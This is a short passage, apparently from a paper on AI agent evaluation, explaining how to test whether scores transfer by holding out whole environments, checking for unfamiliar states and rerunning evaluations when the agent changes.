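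To test whether a score transfers, evaluators can keep entire environments with different tools or a different harness out of the training data and report those results separately. Checks for unfamiliar states, like those by Ezaki and colleagues, can show where a forecast lacks support. Evaluators also need new runs when the agent changes, because old outcomes can become wrong, as they did for DreamTest. The number of environments matters for the same reason as the number of tasks. Three held-out environments provide only three independent tests of transfer, even if each contains a thousand runs.
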